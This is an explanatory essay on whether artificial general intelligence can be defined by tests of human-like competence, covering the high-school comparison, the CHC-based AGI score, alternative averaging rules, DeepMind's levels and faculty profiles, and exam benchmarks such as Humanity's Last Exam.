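# Can artificial general intelligence be defined by tests of human-like competence?

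## The high-school comparison and what a test-based definition contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence comparable to a human's. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, describes it as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Researchers and companies roughly agree on that much, but they disagree about which humans, which tasks and how many tasks count as "most". The answer can have financial consequences. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an expert panel has to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Many proposed definitions use tests to resolve the disagreement, counting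 a machine as AGI when it matches people on some set of them.

An everyday version of this idea compares an AI system with a high-school graduate. A machine that can pass the same exams seems to be at about the same level. Over several years, graduates have also learned which rules their teachers enforce, made friends and fallen out with some of them, and absorbed the jokes, manners and references of one place and time. Hardly any of this appears on the transcript, though employers who hire graduates rely on a good deal of it. The comparison leaves open whether a machine would have to match all of it or only the transcript.

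### School levels as a yardstick

Two well-known uses of the comparison rely heavily on academic results. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, matched OpenAI's language models to stages of schooling: GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. Much of the evidence for the last step came from exams, since GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high-school students on the SAT and Advanced Placement papers. Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed" but used it to argue that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could bring models as smart as PhDs or experts by 2027.

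Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar comparison before GPT-5 launched in August 2025. He said GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Altman placed GPT-3 and GPT-4 at least one stage of schooling higher than Aschenbrenner, who had GPT-3 in elementary school and GPT-4 in high school. The difference is not very surprising, because Altman was describing what a conversation felt like, while Aschenbrenner was going largely by what had impressed people at the time.

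Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticized the comparison. A competent high-schooler could drive, handle customers at a car dealership and be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief, and the models of the day could not. Those models could, however, write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do. The examples are now dated, but the objection behind them holds up better. A single scale for human and machine ability hides the differences between them, since a machine may be far ahead of a teenager in one subject and far behind in another.

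Other researchers have proposed sending the machine to school. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested what became known as the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols in a human university, takes classes the way people do and earns its degree. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his proposal. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), Goertzel counted graduation from elementary school or university among the relatively straightforward ways to recognise human-level AGI, but measuring partial progress towards it looked much more contentious to him.

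The published proposal closest to the high-school comparison is School Learning, a scenario that Adams, Arel and ten colleagues, including Goertzel, describe in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). An AI agent joins a real high-school class as an avatar on a large screen. It receives the textbook in electronic form, and software or hidden staff convert the speech and gestures in the room into symbols, so the agent does not have to see or hear. The agent has to make academic progress at a human student's level. The examiners also look at how it solves problems, survey the other students about its social performance, and may check whether its presence helps or hinders their learning. Adams and colleagues consider understanding human minds and classroom relationships a critical part of the exercise.

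### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Goertzel had not seen the article when he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title around 2002. "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested the same phrase Gubrud had used. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the phrase but liked its echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The book came out in 2005. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General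 Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone else. The term's meaning has since changed, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Many people now use it for superhuman intelligence, while by some older definitions AGI arrived years before OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that it might be here or close.

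### Tests that define and tests that give evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. An operational definition goes further and makes a measuring procedure the meaning of a word. For example, "licensed driver" means someone who has passed the driving test and holds a licence, so there is nothing more to find out about whether such a person is one. The same test is decent evidence that someone is a good driver, but some people who pass it drive badly, and nerves cause some good drivers to fail.

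A necessary test is one that everything of the right kind would pass, so failing it is enough to rule something out. The eyesight check is roughly a necessary test for safe driving, since a person who fails it should not be on the road, but a person who passes may still drive badly. A sufficient test is one that only things of the right kind would pass, so passing it is enough to qualify. Driving alone in unfamiliar cities for a month in winter without a dangerous mistake might be a sufficient test, though plenty of good drivers would fail it. A test must be both necessary and sufficient to define good driving without misclassifying anybody.

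Proposed tests of AGI are seldom both necessary and sufficient. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of them may show that a system is not AGI, but that passing them all might not show that it is. Even the first claim overstates what the tasks can show, because most people could not write the program and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Adams and colleagues concede that their own list of competencies is most likely neither necessary nor sufficient, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats benchmarks as "probably necessary but insufficient evidence" for any claim that AGI is present.

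It is harder to show that passing the tests is sufficient, because that assumes nobody will find a way to pass them without general intelligence. Chess is the standard cautionary example. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, though they cautioned that there might be some trick, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very near. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess without substantial reprogramming.

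The coffee test, a more careful choice, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste. The idea comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever do it. Adams and colleagues argue that cheating would be extremely difficult. Kitchens vary so much, they say, that the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn other household chores too. This is a better argument than anyone had for chess, but it depends on what is economical to build, which changes over time.

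Long lists of tasks have their own weakness, because a program could complete every task without any general ability by recognising which task it faces and handing it to a separate specialist program. The same paper calls this the "big switch statement". The proposed remedy is to test learning as well, and to draw tasks from broad families in surroundings the builders have not seen. For example, a test could use any textbook rather than one the builders know in advance.

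### The five parts

A complete test-based definition has five parts: a reference human, a list of abilities, the tests and the conditions for taking them, a rule for combining the results, and a pass mark. The high-school comparison is attractive partly because schools have already settled all five.

The reference human is the person or group whose performance sets the standard. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), chose a well-educated adult. At every level above the lowest, Morris and colleagues compare the machine with adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. The choice can greatly change how demanding the standard is. The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* points out that a machine able to do whatever any human can do would need Einstein's abilities,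 which almost no humans have. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) doubts that "human" is a usable standard at all, because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools.

A definition's list of abilities determines whether it includes the graduate's friendships and unwritten rules. *A Definition of AGI* covers ten cognitive domains. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks but require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. Adams and colleagues list fourteen areas, including social interaction and emotion as well as memory and reasoning.

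Test conditions include time limits, permitted tools and outside help. For AI systems, many of these are set by the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls its memory, tools and number of attempts. In the School Learning scenario, the hidden staff who turn speech into symbols are a test condition, because the agent would face a much harder exam without them. Preparation time is also a test condition. In the "Turing-AGI Test" of *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the machine first trains for a job, perhaps as a call-centre operator, and then does the work with continuing feedback. It passes if it does as well as a skilled human.

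The combining rule turns many test results into one verdict. If a system scores 100 on nine tests and 0 on the tenth, its average of 90 looks excellent, but it fails under a rule that requires a pass on every test.

Such a rule can also require more than any single person could do. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which requires machines to be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. MIRI suggested making the test exact by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI admits that this is a bit "unfair", since probably no human could pass a long list of such exams, but argues that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train for each job much faster than a person.

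Finally, a test-based definition needs a pass mark, and Morris and colleagues offer several. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A machine that matches the median skilled adult is therefore AGI to a reader who sets the pass mark at "Competent", but not to one who sets it at "Expert".

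| Part | Robot college student test | Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference human | Students who graduate | Adults who have the skill | A well-educated adult |
| Abilities | Whatever the degree demands | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Ten cognitive domains |
| Tests and conditions | The university's own, on the same terms as people | Left open | Psychologists' tests for people, adapted for machines |
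| Combining rule | The university's rules on courses and grades | "Most" tasks must reach the level | One score from 0 to 100% |
| Pass mark | The degree | 50th percentile | 100% |

Scientific American noted that the DeepMind paper doesn't specify which tasks a system must perform, or how many, to count as general rather than narrow. Meredith Ringel Morris, the paper's lead author, called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". Until someone specifies the tasks and the number required, two people can apply the paper's levels to the same machine and get different answers.

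### From a score to intelligence

Even with all five parts in place, a score describes how a machine performed on a test, and "this machine is generally intelligent" is a further claim. In 2023 a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), both sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More results of the same kind could not have settled that disagreement.

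The AI researcher François Chollet gives one reason to resist the step. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data a developer can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. Teachers see this on a small scale in pupils who memorise past papers. Mitchell adds that a machine with a given exam score may not be able to do what a person with that score can do. David Rein of the evaluation group METR told Science News, for *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, that a pass in the bar exam or the medical boards likewise gives few guarantees about messy real work.

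Morris and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining AGI by its capabilities and ignoring the processes behind them. On their view, a machine that can do the tasks is AGI whether or not it thinks or understands as people do, so they don't have to infer an inner quality from performance. They still have to infer from the tasks on the test that the machine can do all the others, because no set of tests comes close to covering what people do. The graduate's employer makes a similar inference when he takes a good transcript as a sign that someone will turn up on time and get on with the rest of the staff. This works often enough because most people who have been through school have learned to do both, but a machine can get the grades without having gone to school.

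## Combining human ability tests into one AGI score

People's abilities tend to go together. Pupils who do well in one subject usually do fairly well in the others, so an employer can learn a good deal from a transcript. Psychologists have studied this pattern for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* uses their results to fill in all five parts of a test-based definition. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who had earlier proposed his own five tasks. Another is Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has written much of the recent work on the theory of human abilities behind the definition. Under this definition, an AGI must be at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult.

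AI researchers had mostly not borrowed from psychology when arguing about general intelligence. Instead, they pointed to batteries of benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions, school mathematics problems and coding exercises. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls this surprising, since psychologists who test people already had a definition of general intelligence.

### From correlated scores to a map of abilities

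Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which maps human mental abilities and is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory's main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in a large number of test scores.

Suppose a thousand people take 20 short tests of abilities and knowledge such as vocabulary, historical facts, number puzzles and rotating shapes mentally. The researcher first calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, 190 in all. A correlation near 1 means people who do well on one test nearly always do well on the other, while one near 0 means a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other. Vocabulary and historical facts might correlate at 0.6, and vocabulary and shape rotation at only 0.3.

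The researcher then uses factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce all 190 numbers. Each test has a "loading" on each factor, which measures how closely the test follows it. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on some factor and historical facts a loading of 0.75, that factor alone predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 between them. The researcher chooses a name for the factor, perhaps "acquired knowledge", based on what the tests with high loadings have in common, and also has to use some judgement about how many factors to keep.

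The factors also correlate with one another, so the researcher can run the same analysis on them. This produces a single general factor, the "g" that Goertzel had in mind when he came to like the name AGI. CHC theory arranges the results in three layers. The top layer is g, and the middle layer contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has already learned). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which things were paired together.

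Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They note that by the 2000s, publishers had revised almost all the major one-on-one intelligence tests along CHC lines, whether or not they said so. They also cite published criticism of the theory.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

The definition turns the broad abilities into ten headings, each worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows what each covers and how OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored.

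| Ability | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, understanding documents, composing, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems that habit and stored knowledge can't solve alone | 0 | 7 |
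| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge quickly and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
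| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each heading has parts with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding a rule from examples) is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the point for adaptation. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to work out the rule for sorting cards from hearing "right" or "wrong".

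Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give sample questions, but they leave evaluators free to use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good result on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they suggest rewording questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This makes it harder to raise a model's score by training it on specific questions. But they accept that this freedom can lead two graders to different totals, so the score is less exact than "57%" looks. An earlier version of the paper had GPT-5 at 58%.

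GPT-5's scores fit the high-school comparison rather well. It got 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three headings closest to school subjects, but only 28 of the other 70.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. Sample questions test whether a system remembers the name of a person it met yesterday or what was on a grocery list, and whether it still follows a formatting standard its user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 could read very long texts, so it could appear to do some of this if the user pasted the earlier conversation back in. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, and they give no storage points for it. They argue that the workaround takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.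 They are similarly wary of search tools that make up for unreliable recall.

It is hard to distinguish an ability from a contortion, in which a model uses a strong skill to make up for a weak one. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could be using its writing skill to compensate for weak reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which allows it to reason this way on harder questions, and gave it credit for the results. People also do long division on paper, which is not usually considered a contortion.

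In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott (2025) examined what it would take for GPT-5 to gain the points it was missing. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, partly because scores were already rising quickly. On part of a spatial reasoning benchmark called SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for where things are, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Only long-term memory storage seemed to them to need a breakthrough, though perhaps no bigger than the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident of this.

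These scores are now old. In August 2026 the authors' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from that April, quoted the same two totals. Newer models have done far better on many other tests, but those results do not convert easily into AGI points. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. That result could not raise the mathematics score above GPT-5's, which was already the maximum of ten points. The AGI score gives no credit for ability beyond that of a well-educated adult, so a model can improve from the level of a good student to that of a research mathematician without raising its score.

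### What an average hides

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the scores in ten areas. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. A high score in one area can therefore make up for a low score in another.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score could mislead. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. It might write an excellent report for a client on Monday and have no memory of the client on Tuesday. They include the total for convenience and recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

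A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more heavily. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4, GPT-5, the 90% system with amnesia and a pocket calculator all get 0%. This seems too harsh, because some people with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and hardly anyone would say that they have no general intelligence.

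Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise, which he also posted on an online forum. His starting point is a formula that includes both kinds of average:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which Fourati uses when p is 0. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is even stricter. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. For example, two abilities scoring 100 and 25 have an ordinary average of 62.5, a geometric mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 40.

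Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 by dividing the area under its curve by 2. If a system's ten scores are equal, the curve is flat and the average equals that shared score. Very uneven scores make the curve drop steeply as p falls, which lowers the average. The table gives his results for the two OpenAI models, using the 58% version of GPT-5's scores, and the result of the same formula for the system with amnesia.

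| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine full marks and one zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 81% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0), with zeros replaced | 0% | 16% | 25% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average height of the curve | 7% | 24% | 38% |

The 24% can be checked roughly by hand. Adding the five heights in the GPT-5 column, with the two end heights halved because they sit at the edges, and dividing by the four gaps between them gives (29 + 50 + 16 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 23.75.

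The table gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, although the true figure is zero, because a single zero score makes the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, in effect one millionth of full marks, which he suggests thinking of as the smallest competence a test could detect. If that number were 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its final score about 36%, with no change in its abilities.

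The final score also depends heavily on GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30 on this ability and is otherwise the same, and he reports that its result improves substantially. Under his formula, even this rather poor memory would more than double the score, from 24% to about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%. That may be fair if memory limits all the model's other abilities, but then the 24% mainly measures memory and only secondarily measures balance.

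Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. Likewise, the 7% it gives GPT-4 is close to that model's 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak evidence, because there is no particular reason why a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of general intelligence, and the match would disappear if the puzzles were harder or easier.

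Some supporters of the definition describe intelligence in a way that fits the stricter scoring rules better than the average. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". If that were literally true, GPT-5's total should be its lowest score, 0%.

The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system is AGI under the definition. No ability can earn more than full marks, so under each of these rules a system scores 100% if and only if it gets full marks on all ten abilities. The choice does affect how far from AGI a system appears to be when it falls short, and therefore headlines such as "halfway to AGI". It also matters if someone lowers the pass mark. Khoja's forecast was for a score above 95%, and a system could get 96% while missing four of the ten points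 for long-term memory storage.

### Weights, headings and pass marks

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. There is no obvious reason why reading and writing should count as much as hearing, or why speed should count as much as reasoning. The researchers largely concede this, saying that other weightings could be reasonable and that their results depend on the choice of weights.

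GPT-5 got 97% of the points on the three transcript-like abilities and 40% on the other seven, so its total depends on how much each group counts. If the three made up half of the total instead of 30%, GPT-5 would score 68%. If they made up a tenth, it would score 46%. Two people who accept every test result could therefore disagree about how close GPT-5 is to AGI. Someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as learning and literacy could put it two-thirds of the way there, while someone who thinks machines acquire such things too easily could put it below halfway.

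With equal weights, the score also depends heavily on how the abilities are divided. The definition counts storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities. If they were one, with the same weight as each of the others, GPT-5 would score 20 out of 100 for the combined ability. Its average over the nine abilities would rise from 57% to 61%, and its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%, because no ability would score zero. Anyone who wants to penalise gaps therefore has to decide first how finely to divide the abilities.

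Fourati also shows this in the scores for individual abilities. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five smaller scores, including the zero for adaptation. Taking the geometric mean of those five instead, with the same weights and the same replacement for zeros, lowers it to 19%. The model's 60% for auditory processing falls almost to zero, because it scored no points for rhythm, musical judgement or hearing the separate sounds in words. Yet most people would not conclude that someone who can't keep time has almost no ability to process sound.

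Another objection to the 100% pass mark is that hardly any adult would reach it. Many educated people can do any one item on the list, but few can solve calculus problems, discuss the posture of Greek statues, judge a melody and also remember a long film in detail. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing what well-educated individuals often have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. They also say that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. This clarifies the standard but doesn't increase the number of people who could meet it. A lower mark would allow more people to pass, but also more machines with serious gaps in their abilities.

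### Categories drawn from differences between people

Factor analysis works entirely from differences between people. If everyone in the sample gets full marks on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and the test can't contribute to any factor. Almost all adults can tell a cup from a saucer and remember that they had breakfast. These abilities are essential to ordinary life, but ordinary adults differ so little in them that a factor analysis of their scores would barely detect them. This matters when testing a machine, because the factors may leave out much of what people share and the machine may lack.

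The same limitation can change what a test measures. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, shows a grid of shapes with one missing and asks which shape completes the pattern. Nearly everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly, so differences in their scores mostly reflect reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points better when the same problems were described in writing, which put them ahead of most people. For those models, the picture test measured poor visual perception at least as much as poor reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott draw much the same conclusion and suspect that perception still held down GPT-5's reasoning score.

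Hendrycks and colleagues do not answer this objection directly in their main text. They defend their approach more generally by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start from humans. They also accept that the ten abilities depend on one another and that many tasks need several at once. Understanding a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory.

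The tasks provide a better answer than the theory does. Almost no educated adult would get some of them wrong, such as saying what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete or noticing that a video shows something physically impossible. These questions would be useless for ranking adults, and their inclusion shows that the authors did not rely only on what separates one person from another. But they don't have a systematic way to find the abilities people share, so it is hard to know how many are still missing.

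### DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's researchers have taken a different approach to the total score, beginning with the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. The levels form a grid of performance, measured in percentiles of skilled adults, and generality, which separates systems that do one thing from systems that do many. A chess program that beats every human ranks at the top of the narrow systems but does not count as general. This avoids the mistake that people once made about chess, because no amount of skill at one task can move a system into the general column. A separate scale describes how much autonomy users give a system.

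*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the grid high marks for making generality part of the definition from the start, so that nobody can adjust it when judging a particular system. The same review gives only partial marks for testability because the grid came without tests. Morris and colleagues also did not set up a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

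A second DeepMind team, which again included Morris and Shane Legg, set out a way to do the testing in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, complain that earlier efforts, among which they cite the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They list ten faculties of their own:

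- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory, with storage and retrieval together
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

The last two abilities on the list combine several of the others. The list draws on psychological theory, experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. This range of evidence partly answers the objection about differences between people, because a patient who loses one ability after a brain injury but keeps the rest can reveal something that all healthy people share. Burnell and colleagues still regard the list as a starting point. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and machines will probably turn out to have abilities that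 people lack.

Burnell and colleagues' list of mental faculties does not include speed, although they want evaluators to measure it across all the faculties. Speed doesn't fit well as a mental faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. In the AGI score, it is worth ten points, of which GPT-5 earned three.

The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks that test particular faculties. The tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for people, an independent party should check them, and they should be "held out", meaning the developers have never seen them and can't have trained the system on them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Finally, evaluators calculate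 the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues try to discount the help such tools give. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and testing the model separately may not be practical or very informative. But when the whole system is tested, it can seem more intelligent because someone gave it a better harness. A search engine can also turn a test of memory for historical events into a test of searching. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and want evaluators to decide how to handle these problems for each test.

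Their protocol has no total score, so it needs no weights between faculties. It still has to combine results from many tasks into one score for each faculty, which again means choosing a kind of average. They mention adding up the results as the simplest method but prefer a statistical model that also accounts for how hard each question is. They also write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence, so in practice a system must pass on every faculty.

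Such a rule is stricter than it sounds. One of their example profiles is of a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which they describe as matching at least half of the sample. It would beat half of the sample on each faculty, but most of those people would beat it on at least one other. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because they are related, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, it would be only one in eleven. A machine with this apparently average profile would therefore have a combination of abilities that most high-school graduates lack.

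Burnell and colleagues used imaginary systems in their example profiles because many of the tests did not exist yet. Good benchmarks existed for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, although developers could see the questions in many of them. Large gaps remained in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and DeepMind was working with academics to fill them.

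## Tests of knowledge and tests of learning something new

Tests of knowledge are much easier to find than tests of learning. Schools set exams every year, and a researcher who wants to compare a machine with a ten-year-old can download last year's exam. A test of learning needs material that is new to the machine, which is hard to find when the machine was trained on much of the internet. Researchers therefore began with exams, and many turned to puzzles and games only after machines had started to pass exams.

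### School exams for machines

In *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (2016), Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI argued that exams are a better test of AI than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Exams have an answer key, so nobody has to judge whether a machine seems intelligent. Their questions range from easy to hard, so researchers can make progress before solving the difficult problems. Children take the same exams, so machines are easy to compare with people.

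The main example was New York State's science exam for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten. One question is which of four words names the movement of soil by wind or water, and a search engine can find the answer, erosion. Another is whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skating race. Programs that counted which words tend to occur together did badly on this question, because "grass" often appears near "race" and "sand" near "surface". A more reliable program has to work out that skates need a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth. Arithmetic problems can mislead programs in a similar way. A team that won five games and lost three has played eight, but a boy who had eight balloons and lost two has six, so "lost" goes with addition in one problem and subtraction in the other.

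Several groups built programs for particular exams. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) lists one from 2004 that more or less passed two sections of the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, and another that scored 49% on official SAT geometry questions. It also mentions a project to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exams. Language models that were not built for any particular exam later outperformed such programs.

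Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that exams measured the wrong things. Examiners leave out what every pupil knows because it can't help them rank pupils, and factor analysis also misses this shared knowledge. Examiners don't ask, for example, whether a watermelon can be folded or when a cow that died yesterday will be alive again.

Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test common sense indirectly. In one question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical one in a dark room, and the pupil has to say what the experiment tests. Answering requires knowing that the first plant gets light and the second doesn't. Davis accepted that exams do this, but only sporadically and with poor coverage. He proposed writing tests that would be easy for people and hard for computers. His objection has held up well, since models passed many exams while still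 making mistakes that no pupil would make.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Leading models eventually scored over 90% on the most popular knowledge tests, which left little room to tell the models apart. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created in response. Its 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects, need graduate-level or very specialised knowledge, and are meant to be too hard to answer with a quick internet search. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

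Many of the original questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had faulty wording or wrong official answers, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer. The two organisations that created the exam have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 questions that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, adopted it in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

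The top two models both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. This is probably because a reasoning question often contains most of the information needed to answer it, while a question about an obscure fact doesn't help a model that hasn't stored the fact.

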